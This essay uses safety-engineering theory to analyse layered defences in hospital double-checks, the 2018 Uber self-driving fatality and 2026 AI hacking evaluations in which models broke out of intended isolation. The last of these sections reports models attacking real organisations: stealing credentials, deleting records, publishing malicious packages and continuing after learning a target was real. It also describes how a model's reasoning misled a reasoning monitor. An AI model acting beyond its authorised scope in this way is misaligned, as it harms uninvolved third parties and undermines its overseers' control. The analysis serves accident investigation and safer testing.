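Hospitals often require two nurses to check a high-risk medicine before a patient receives it. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses give medicines to children in hospital. Very few of the required double checks they observed were independent. When the rules required a double check, doing one was not clearly associated with fewer errors.

One nurse may "prime" a check by telling the other what the answer should be. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review of what helps and hinders nurses, warns that a signature for a completed check does not prove that the second nurse checked independently. Interruptions, crowded wards, heavy workloads, the lack of a free colleague and a belief that the check is unnecessary all hinder checking. A systematic review cited in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found insufficient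 evidence that double-checking lowers error rates. However, most of the studies it covered had not established whether nurses checked independently, so poor results may only reflect checks that were not done properly.

*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison in which researchers found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. The difference is about one error per 1,160 medicines, and the researchers doubted that it mattered clinically. If the first nurses were equally careful in both conditions, the second nurse stopped about 29% of the errors that reached them. A second nurse who independently caught 90% would have reduced the rate to about 0.3 per 1,000.

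Simulations suggest how a double check can fail even with two people present. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, researchers recorded 29 errors that staff had made before the double check but that had not yet reached the patient. Staff caught none of them during the check. In 14 cases, the nurses discussed the incorrect step without recognising the mistake. In *Opioid Room of Horrors* (2025), hospital staff carried out a median of one of the seven items in a double check. The dose was the item they checked most often, but fewer than half checked it.

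*Medical error in neonatal units*, an Italian survey of 89 units, found that those that double-checked only high-risk drugs during preparation had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that double-checked everything. But units with no double check did not differ clearly from those that double-checked everything, which weakens the case that more checking prevents errors. The units also counted their own errors, and a unit that looks for mistakes may report more of them.

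### Three ways to lose safety by adding people

After the September 2001 attacks, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure. He gave three reasons, which also apply to safety checks.

An added part may introduce its own common-cause failure. Sagan's example, reprinted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, is an aircraft whose engines sometimes fail by exploding or catching fire. He assumed that 40% of engine failures destroy the other engines too. If each engine fails on 1 flight in 1,000 and the aircraft can fly on any one of them, the risk of losing all power with a single engine is 1 in 1,000. With two engines it falls to about 0.8 in 1,000, because the aircraft can survive a failure that leaves the other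 engine intact. With three it rises to about 1.2 in 1,000, because each engine adds a 0.4 in 1,000 chance of destroying the rest. Extra layers eventually stopped helping in the beta-factor example, but here the third engine makes the aircraft less safe than it would be with one. Adding guards carries a similar risk, because each new recruit may be an insider working for the attackers.

Sagan's second reason is *social shirking*, his term for people slackening because they expect others to do the work. Engineers can multiply failure rates for pumps and valves because having a backup doesn't change how a pump or valve behaves, but a guard who knows there is a backup may slacken. In Sagan's model, as described in Bunn's *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), one guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn then tried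 multiplying everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for each added guard instead. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition multiplies by 0.85 | Each addition multiplies by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | over 99% |

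Sagan's conclusion therefore depends heavily on how shirking grows with the number of guards, and Bunn pointed out that no public data settled the question. He considered the multiplying version more plausible, since many sites employ large guard forces and their managers evidently don't believe that the sixth guard makes the rest useless. Adding guards can also make each one try harder. Guards at some American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might stand and fight.

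Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulated all three of Sagan's mechanisms. Adding guards could reduce security because of insiders. Shirking alone only wasted money, although it made the insider problem worse because more guards had to be recruited. But he assumed that a guard's effectiveness never drops below 55%, which largely rules out a collapse from shirking. *Redundancy and Reliability*, an economic model of free-riding, shows that a more redundant system can be less reliable under other assumptions.

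Sagan's third reason is that people who feel protected take more risks. He applied this to the space shuttle Challenger, whose booster joints each had two rubber O-rings, the second as a backup for the first. On the night before the launch, four senior managers at the company that made the boosters wanted to postpone because of the cold. A NASA official's reminder about the backup ring helped change their minds. The cold had stiffened both rings, so the backup failed too. The sociologist Diane Vaughan instead attributes the decision to NASA's rules and engineering culture, which had come to treat risky launches as normal. The two explanations are compatible, since a culture can teach people to trust a backup.

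Bunn's answer to the lack of data was to collect some from exercises in which mock attackers try to break into a site. He conceded that guards know when an exercise is under way, so they are less likely to shirk during it. Airports can avoid this problem because, as Cymek notes, their scanners insert fake images of weapons among the real bags. This makes threats less rare and can test screeners on an ordinary shift. A hospital could do the same by having the tool occasionally propose a wrong rate that the pump cannot deliver. The software firm would have to build the test, and all three parties would have to agree on who must ensure that a planted dose never reaches a patient.

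## The 2018 Uber test-car death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted its own driving software to a Volvo XC90, and a safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Volvo's automatic emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. This prevented two safeguards from giving conflicting commands, as had happened at Überlingen, but it also left the car with one fewer safeguard.

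The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates transport accidents and does not assign blame.

### The last six seconds

Uber's software combined readings from radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and used the class to predict where the object would go. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. Whenever an object's class changed, the software predicted its path without using its earlier positions. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only if it had consistently classified that person as a pedestrian, which it never did here.

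| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | "Other", not moving | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, not moving | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, not moving | Looking down |
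| 1.5 | "Other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, directly ahead; recognises an emergency and holds back braking | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Stops holding back, sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer left |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph, and the driver braked 0.7 seconds later.

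The one-second delay was deliberate. When avoiding a collision would take harder or more sudden braking than Uber's limits allowed, the software waited a second so that it could check the hazard was real or the driver could take over. It did not alert her when the wait began. After the wait, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. The delay made a collision more likely to become unavoidable, because a car at 43 mph travels about 19 metres in a second.

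A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that even if the software had braked without delay when it recognised the emergency, as hard as its limits allowed, the car would still have hit the woman at about 30 mph. One of those limits controlled how quickly braking could build up. Uber later raised it fourfold, which on the same assumptions would have reduced the impact speed to a little over 20 mph.

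Uber told the NTSB that it feared false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. This was a reasonable worry, because a car that stops suddenly in traffic is more likely to be hit from behind. In 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in self-driving mode, another vehicle rear-ended the test car, though the NTSB does not attribute these to needless braking.

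### Three controllers of one set of brakes

Three parties could in principle have stopped the car:

- Uber's software could brake, within the limits that Uber had set.
- Volvo's factory system could warn a driver of a collision ahead and brake if the driver did nothing, but it was off.
- The safety driver could brake or steer at any moment, and doing so would have switched off Uber's software.

Braking was therefore designed as an any-can-act arrangement, which raises the risk of false alarms. Uber's decisions reduced that risk but made a missed emergency more likely.

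Early reports gave a vague reason for switching off Volvo's system. According to Fortune (2018), Uber told investigators that it wanted to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". The final report explains that Uber's radars and Volvo's used the same frequencies, so each system might misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritise between braking commands from the two systems. Volvo accepted that the systems were incompatible and had enabled Uber to design the car so that the factory system switched off. According to Streetsblog USA (2019), Uber also explained that Volvo had designed the car for a human driver.

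Volvo later simulated what its system would have done in 20 versions of the encounter, varying the woman's walking speed and angle. With no reaction from the driver, braking gave her time to walk clear in 17 versions, and the car hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The system's stated limits also suggest a less favourable outcome. It worked for pedestrians and cyclists at up to 43 mph, about the car's speed at the time, and could slow the car by at most 30 mph. But independent testing by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, supports the general result. When Thatcham recreated the crash on a closed course with a motorised dummy, a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

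Volvo's simulated system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and begun braking at 1.4 seconds. Police tests of the road surface suggest that the car could have stopped in about 21 metres, so the last moment to start braking fully was just over a second before impact. Volvo's warning would have given the driver nearly a second and a half to react before then, whereas Uber's alert came too late for the car to stop.

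### Removing a supplier's safeguard

Uber acted as an *integrator*, an organisation that builds a system from parts supplied by others. An integrator can prevent conflict between two controllers by removing one of them. The remaining controller must then do everything the removed one did, or there will be situations that neither handles. The NTSB criticised Uber for switching off the warning and braking functions of Volvo's system "without replacing their full capabilities". For instance, Uber's software would not brake hard only to soften an impact, whereas Volvo's would.

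Uber relied on the safety driver to brake when the software did not. Its procedures required her to watch the road, keep her hands and foot near the controls and intervene in an emergency, so on paper there was no authority gap. But when the software began to withhold braking, she was looking down and it had not alerted her, so in practice nobody was controlling the brakes. She looked up a moment later, too late to avoid the collision.

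Such a gap is hard to notice before an accident, as Rasmussen warned. Uber's fleet had driven the same route about 50,000 times, and on almost every trip the missing safeguard would have made no difference.

Uber later prevented the conflict while leaving Volvo's system on. When it resumed testing on public roads nine months after the crash, it had moved its radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system took priority when both tried to brake. Uber had also stopped holding back braking, and it reported no increase in false alarms. That result is less reassuring because the cars were now limited to 25 mph, compared with 45 mph in Tempe.

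### The colleague, the camera and the state

Uber had already removed another layer of defence by cutting the crew of each test car from two people to one. Until the autumn of 2017, one person watched the road from the driver's seat while the other recorded the software's behaviour on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, who recorded on a tablet that made the task simpler. This allowed Uber to put more cars on the road. Fortune (2019) notes that other companies, including General Motors' self-driving affiliate Cruise, used two people in each car.

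The NTSB thought that a second person in the car could also spot a danger and would remind the driver of her duties. Watching for hazards was not that person's main job, and experiments on social loafing suggest that two people do not always watch twice as well as one. But the driver probably would not have streamed a television programme throughout the trip with a colleague in the next seat.

Having drivers work alone probably weakened Uber's supervision too. Every car had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a problem. Uber encouraged drivers to report one another, but a driver working alone had no colleague to see her using a phone. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings before the crash. She had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

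Uber had reason to expect the problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 drivers breaking its ban on phones and dismissed nine of them. Researchers also knew that people watch an automated system less closely when it seldom fails, a tendency called *automation complacency*. The safety driver had completed this route 73 times with the software in control. Like social loafing, complacency can weaken a layer of defence without its planners noticing.

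Arizona could have asked how Uber managed these risks, but it did not require companies to apply before testing. An order the governor signed 17 days before the crash required a written statement only from companies testing cars with nobody inside. Uber always had someone in the car, so it submitted nothing. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, had no standards for automated driving and invited developers to send it safety reports voluntarily. Federal rules did not require automatic emergency braking either, so Uber broke no federal rule by turning off Volvo's system.

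Arizona could have set stricter rules. California required a permit and specialised training for safety drivers. After the crash, Pennsylvania issued voluntary guidance that called for either a second person or extra driver training above 25 mph. Arizona suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash but did not change its rules for other developers, who could still test there as Uber had in November 2019. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require an application with a plan for inattentive drivers, and that NHTSA make its safety reports compulsory and evaluate them.

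Several parties removed or weakened layers, but Uber made most of the decisions. It set the braking limits, switched off Volvo's system, removed the second person from the car and neglected the recordings. It had no safety division or formal safety plan, and its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in the field. The NTSB attributed Uber's failings to an inadequate safety culture, which fits Reason's argument that culture is the factor most likely to weaken many defences together. The crash is therefore more a case of one integrator controlling most of the layers and weakening several at once than of separate organisations failing to coordinate.

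### The driver's share of the blame

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was that the driver was not watching the road or the software. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross away from a crosswalk, probably while impaired by drugs. Visual Expert, a commentator's website, objects that this list leaves out the faults in Uber's software. The NTSB's detailed findings cover those faults, but its short statement of cause, which readers are more likely to remember, does not.

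Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023). *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal article, reports that Uber had quickly settled with the victim's family. In 2020 Uber announced the sale of its self-driving unit for $4 billion.

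*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. Blaming the human nearest the machine protects the technology's reputation.

Elish expects blame to fall on the human operator soon after a widely publicised accident, before anyone has established the causes. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The public heard about these accidents nearly two years after the first one. By then inquiries had assigned fault to the manufacturer, and the technicians escaped blame. In Tempe, television stations repeatedly showed footage of the driver looking down, and within days the police chief said Uber would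 probably not be at fault but left open charges against the driver. Elish published her article before the final investigation report and the criminal charge, so she had not fitted her idea to the outcome.

The case for holding the driver responsible is nevertheless strong. Her job was to watch the road, and she knew that Uber banned phones. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone, once for 26.5 seconds. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her bag and that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data contradicted her. Arizona law also prohibited drivers from watching video.

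Billeaud and Snow report in *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* that the driver told police the woman "came out of nowhere". But investigators found that nothing had blocked the driver's view and that the streetlights were adequate. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start reacting. That estimate is probably too low, because the calculation seems to subtract the time the car needs to stop from the time to impact. A braking car covers less ground in that time than one at full speed, so the driver could have started braking about a second later and still stopped.

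*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* questions whether anyone could reasonably respond instantly in the driver's situation. Probably no one could, but she would not have needed to if she had been watching the road. Elish's idea explains the outcome only in part, because the driver had little control over how the software classified the pedestrian but full control over whether she watched television. Her fault does not reduce Uber's, since Uber knew that its drivers used phones and still made one driver's attention the last defence.

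The plea ended the case without a trial, so the case gives courts little guidance on how to divide fault among a safety driver, the company that employs her and the state that allows the testing. The probation was due to run until July 2026.

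## The 2026 AI security tests that reached real companies

Between January and July 2026, AI models from four developers got into the computer systems of real organisations during hacking exercises that should have been simulations. Irregular, an Israeli security company, ran the exercises for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. The developers controlled some layers of defence and Irregular controlled others, whereas Uber controlled most of the layers that failed in Tempe. For months, neither the developers nor Irregular noticed that the test environment had a working internet connection.

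Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can hack so that they know what safeguards it needs. In a *capture-the-flag* exercise, the model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine on the network to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the "flag". The developer switches off the filters that would block hacking in the released product, because they would hide what the model can do. Irregular supplies the fictional company and its network, so it is the vendor of the test environment. The developer is the operator, although it also supplies the model.

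### Seven runs at Anthropic, and three other developers

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, first disclosed these incidents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had begun looking a week earlier, after OpenAI revealed a separate incident in which its agents had broken out of an isolated test and into the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents across six runs, the earliest in April. It had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion before Anthropic contacted them.

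In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January. Its July search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for an outside review. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had a Claude model review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, but found no other case as serious. The total is now seven runs, each lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours.

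OpenAI (2026) disclosed its own case on 4 August, six days after Irregular told the company about it. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) gives only second-hand accounts of the cases at Meta and Google, and its account of the Google case comes from the Wall Street Journal.

| Developer | Model | When | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task |
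| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | April to July | Took login details and user data from a company whose name matched the fictional target's, and deleted records |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | April to July | Published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems, then got into a security company's database |
| Anthropic | Internal research model | April to July | Scanned about 9,000 targets and got into one company's application, then stopped |
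| Google | A Gemini model | May | Reached systems at three companies |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1, before release | Early July | Accessed information and changed a website's database |
| OpenAI | Not named | By late July | Broke into a real website and used login details it had found to operate the site |

### A misunderstanding, an error or an unlucky name

Anthropic and Irregular explain the open connection differently. In July, Anthropic attributed the internet access to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", but it also called the cause a misconfiguration. A misunderstanding would mean the companies understood their agreement differently, perhaps because some of Irregular's other exercises allow internet access. A misconfiguration would mean somebody meant to close the connection and failed. Testing the network would have revealed the problem in either case, but only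 a clearer agreement would prevent another misunderstanding.

Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, gave both explanations in November in Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. He described "a misunderstanding due to an error" that left the isolation controls wrongly set, and also blamed time pressure.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, focuses on a company name that Irregular's engineers invented for one exercise, which turned out to match a real but little-known domain. Irregular normally checks for such overlaps but missed this one. Irregular says that the instructions gave the target's addresses inside the simulation, and that models stayed there in the vast majority of runs. Anthropic says its prompts set no limits on where to look. Both statements can be true, because telling a model where its target is does not forbid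 it from looking elsewhere.

Irregular also argues that some tests need internet access to be realistic, because real attackers use the internet. That is fair, but it doesn't explain these incidents, since Anthropic and OpenAI both say the exercises should have been isolated. The time pressure Irregular describes is more relevant. An assessment involves at least thousands of simulations, usually within 48 to 72 hours, which leaves little time to check the environment.

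Irregular traces all the disclosures to "a single evaluation scenario", but Anthropic says each of its three original incidents involved a different one. The matching name explains the Opus 4.7 and OpenAI cases, and Irregular reports that models from several developers attacked that domain. The name does not explain the harmful software package or the model that scanned 9,000 targets. These cases had the open connection in common.

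Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objects in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". He is right. Engineers may have only one fault to repair, but several organisations lost data or control of their systems, and each needs to know it was affected.

Woodward also noticed that Irregular gives three reasons for the name clash: somebody made a mistake, the domain was too obscure to find, and new domains can appear after engineers have written a test. Irregular proposes rechecking names before each run, which would directly address only the third.

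Irregular said it had waited to publish its post until all the relevant customers had commented. But The Record's article on the post counts only three developers, and Google's case seems to have become public later. Earlier that month, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that the company had declined to say whether other clients were affected.

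### Who owned which layer

Anthropic has published the most detail, so its tests are the easiest to break down into layers.

| Layer | Owner | State during the incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | Irregular | Missing, because the connection was open |
| Instructions to the model | Anthropic, with details of the scenario from Irregular | Said there was no internet access and set no limits on targets |
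| Choice of target name | Irregular | Matched a real domain in at least one of the four incidents |
| Filters against hacking | Anthropic | Deliberately off |
| Live monitoring | Either company could have done it | Missing |
| Review of logs afterwards | Either company could have done it | Found nothing until July |
| The model's own judgement | Anthropic, which trained the model | Ended one attack |

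Most of these layers depended on the belief that the network was closed. Anthropic could safely leave the filters off only if the model could not reach outside the test environment. The prompt stated as fact that the network was closed. A clash of names would have been harmless on a closed network, and live monitoring would have seemed less urgent if nothing in the environment was real. This was a common-cause failure, and the shared fraction of failures was probably far larger than the 10% in the beta-factor example. Anthropic conceded in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense".

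The prompt failed as a defence and also gave the model a reason to treat a real website as part of the simulation. The statement "You do not have internet access" is true only while the isolation works. Anthropic now asks outside testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still apply if the isolation fails. This change takes almost no effort and makes the prompt less dependent on the network layer, provided that the model obeys.

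Switching off the filters resembles Uber's decision to switch off Volvo's emergency braking. In both cases there was a good reason to remove the safeguard, but nothing replaced it. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked its three original incidents. It has since built a narrower filter that stops a model from escaping the test environment or using an unexpected internet connection. This should protect outsiders while letting the developer measure how well the model hacks.

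Log review had little chance of success as Anthropic practised it. The company generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts. If a reviewer had picked 1% of the transcripts at random, the chance of including any of the six runs that Anthropic reported in July would have been

1 − 0.99⁶ = 0.059, or about 6%.

With a 10% sample, the chance would have been about 47%. These sampling rates are invented, and a reviewer who picked the right transcript would still have to spot the problem in it. Irregular says that models usually strayed late in a run, often after hundreds of turns, and that hacking tests are full of activity that looks suspicious anyway.

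Some layers belonged to outsiders who had never agreed to take part. The Mythos 5 package went to PyPI, a public registry from which programmers install software, and PyPI's security system removed it within about an hour. Anthropic believes all 15 systems that ran the package belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. One of these scanners leaked its login details, which the model used to get into that company's database. A protective system therefore gave the model access, just as the fighter sweep over Iraq, also a protective measure, endangered the helicopters.

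### How far the models were misled

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which had believed they were in a simulation. In September it largely withdrew this reading. It now says the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, and that they were reckless in pursuing their task.

The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each result the model had received during the run, without context, to separate copies of the model. The copies classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system, whereas during the run the model had identified only about 1% that way in its written reasoning.

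Anthropic also reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package. Adding evidence that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which the model wrote that it was real from about 11% to 88%. With or without that evidence, the model acted outside the test environment in about 45% of reruns. Only an unambiguous line stating that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from doing so, and in 22% of the reruns with that line, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead.

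An accurate prompt might therefore have prevented some of the harm, but probably not all of it. When Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the named systems were in scope, the model stopped immediately in 90% of reruns. When the model had taken three more turns after the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. The original run had more than 1,800 actions, so a limit stated once at the start might have had little effect by the end.

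The internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic now thinks this may have been luck, since the model kept attacking in most reruns. The exact percentages in all these results are uncertain because Anthropic was studying its own models, using edited transcripts and AI graders. The direction of the findings is more believable because it is unflattering to Anthropic.

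A separate test supports the doubts about Mythos 5. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access in a hacking exercise, and Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real software project. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the institute found the model continued even when told its target was a real person unrelated to the test.

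The model's reasoning can also mislead another layer. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads the model's reasoning after a run and looks for reckless behaviour. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. In Cymek's experiments, inspectors contributed most reliably when they could not see a partner's answers. By the same logic, at least one monitor should look only at where the network traffic is going, not at the model's explanation.

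### Why one fault reached four developers

The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026) calls the disclosures "one story about a single point of failure". The developers are rivals with separate staff and models, but their mistakes were not independent because they had all hired the same company, Irregular, to build the environment where their models ran. A developer that added its own layers of defence would still have been exposed if those layers assumed that Irregular's network was closed.

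With so many runs, the fault was likely to show up somewhere. Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs went wrong, or about 1 in 23,500, and Irregular puts the rate at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. If every assessment had 5,000 runs and each run went wrong independently at Anthropic's rate, the chance of at least one breach would be about 19% in one assessment and 88% over ten. The real failures were more clustered than this assumes, since four of the six runs attacked the same company. Anthropic's total also seems to include tests from other sources, so the rate in Irregular's exercises may have been higher.

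Only Irregular could compare what happened across all four developers. If somebody had noticed the January breach, Irregular could have closed the connection before the later breaches. Sharing a vendor helped once Anthropic reported the problem. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. Lahav told Bloomberg that the fix took less than a day. With four different testing companies, one error would be less likely to affect all four developers, but each company would have to find its own errors.

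Monitoring might have shortened the delay. The AI Security Institute's exercise began on 25 July, and its security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July. According to OpenAI, staff contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. The newsletter Risky Bulletin concluded from the summer's cases that the AI sector had neglected the tools it needs to monitor its models.

Better records would also help a developer find out which of its tests a fault had affected. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that customers often cannot inspect the infrastructure they depend on, so they should be able to ask, months later, whether their runs passed through a faulty configuration. With such a record, Anthropic might have found the January transcripts in July, when its first search missed them. Staff came across them by accident a few weeks later.

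The Next Web also claims the story "was never about the models", which goes too far. Mythos 5 attacked a real project in the institute's test, where nobody had left a connection open by mistake. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, Anthropic said its models took unauthorised actions on US government websites during other evaluations. The shared vendor explains why several developers had the same open connection, but not why some models kept using it.

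### Reason's model and STAMP

Reason's model fits much of this case. The open connection was a latent condition that did no harm in most runs. In two of Anthropic's incidents, the model began looking elsewhere only after it had trouble reaching its simulated target, so a second weakness had to coincide with the first. Reason would also have looked for the causes behind Lahav's "human error", and Irregular's deadlines are an obvious candidate. Hopkins's point that major accidents come from absent barriers also fits, because nobody was watching the runs live.

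Drawing the layers as slices hides how they affected one another. The false statement in the prompt was a hole in one slice that also weakened another, the model's judgement. The drawing also doesn't show that both companies could have checked the network before each test and that neither did so effectively. Several of the existing layers would have worked better if they had not depended on the assumption that the network was closed, but someone using the drawing might conclude that the tests needed more layers.

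A STAMP analysis would start with the safety constraint that no model may run with its filters off while it can reach outside systems. Irregular could enforce this by closing the connection, and Anthropic by refusing to start a run until somebody had tested the connection. In both companies' process models the network was closed, and no feedback from the network corrected this. There may have been an authority gap over who had to check, though the contract is not public and may have assigned the task. There was certainly an authority mismatch, since the model could reach far more than either company thought.

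STPA's questions about stopping an action also apply to the January incident. Anthropic has said little about it except that the model broke into outside systems "after being unable to abort its task". If the exercise gave the model no way to end the run, even sound judgement by the model could not have worked as a layer of defence. An analyst using Reason's model could record this as a hole, but one using STPA would look for it deliberately, because the method lists a missing stop command among its unsafe control actions.

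STAMP also covers regulators, and there was little control at that level in this case. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that outside evaluators have no uniform rules and face a lopsided balance of power and possible conflicts of interest with the companies they assess. Leading AI companies promised in late September to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but the promise is voluntary.

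The findings still depend on where the analyst draws the boundary. Carlucci and colleagues drew theirs at the edge of the developer's organisation, which would have excluded Irregular. Anthropic did something similar in practice when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in spring 2026. It tightened its own systems considerably, but later admitted that this work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

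### "As if the responsibility were ours alone"

Anthropic wrote in July that many factors had contributed to the breaches, but that it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". A month later it denied that its internal security had contributed at all, since the breaches took place in a third party's environment. The denial is accurate in the narrow sense that no model had to break out of Anthropic's own systems. But Anthropic did contribute by choosing to run models without filters in an environment whose isolation it had not verified.

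In practice, the promise amounts to duplicated ownership. Each company treats a layer as entirely its own, even when the other company is also looking after it. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and resumed them under new rules, which it also follows internally. Before a test, the testing company should:

- verify that the environment has no internet access, unless the test requires it
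- have the model try to escape, under close human supervision
- confirm that the exercise has a solution, because models look elsewhere when it has none
- state in the prompt which targets and actions are allowed.

During the test, a monitor should watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end any run that goes out of scope.

This approach addresses social loafing, because a company that acts as if it alone were responsible has no reason to make less effort. When each checker relies on the other, social loafing can cancel the benefit of a second check.

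Anthropic can adopt this attitude itself but cannot guarantee that Irregular will, and Irregular might check less carefully once it knows its customer is checking too. The two checks could also fail for the same reason. If Anthropic only read Irregular's configuration file, an error in its description of the network would mislead both companies. Anthropic would learn more by trying to reach the internet from inside the environment.

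Duplicated ownership slows testing and causes false alarms, since either company can halt a run. Irregular says that most existing monitors flag the hacking that a model is supposed to do in these tests. A needless halt may be acceptable when the alternative is an attack on a third party, but it matters more to a testing company with 48 hours to finish thousands of runs. The rules will probably last only if developers also give testing companies more time.

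Anthropic could impose its rules because it decides who gets its unreleased models. A small company that buys a security test lacks that leverage and may have to accept the vendor's word that the network is closed.

### The outside reviews

Almost everything known about these incidents comes from the companies involved. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for an initial eight-week investigation. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR researchers had also received employee-level access to internal systems for safety reviews. As of mid-November 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings on the incidents.

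METR runs its own tests, so it knows the work well and has a stake in how people judge such tests. On 31 August METR (2026) said that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

Irregular promised a white paper on how to run these tests safely but had not announced a publication date by 3 November, according to EconoTimes. Woodward complained that Irregular's August post contained no details an outsider could check, such as dates or named owners for each repair. The white paper may have the same weakness if it gives only general advice.

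The Record reported in August that it was unclear whether any regulator or police force had opened an investigation. On 12 November the Australian government's cyber security website published *Securing AI testing environments*, general guidance that makes no finding about Irregular. It advises organisations to limit what a model under test can reach and to rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, which were the main defences left in Anthropic's tests once the network was open.

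## An AI coding agent that deleted a company's production data

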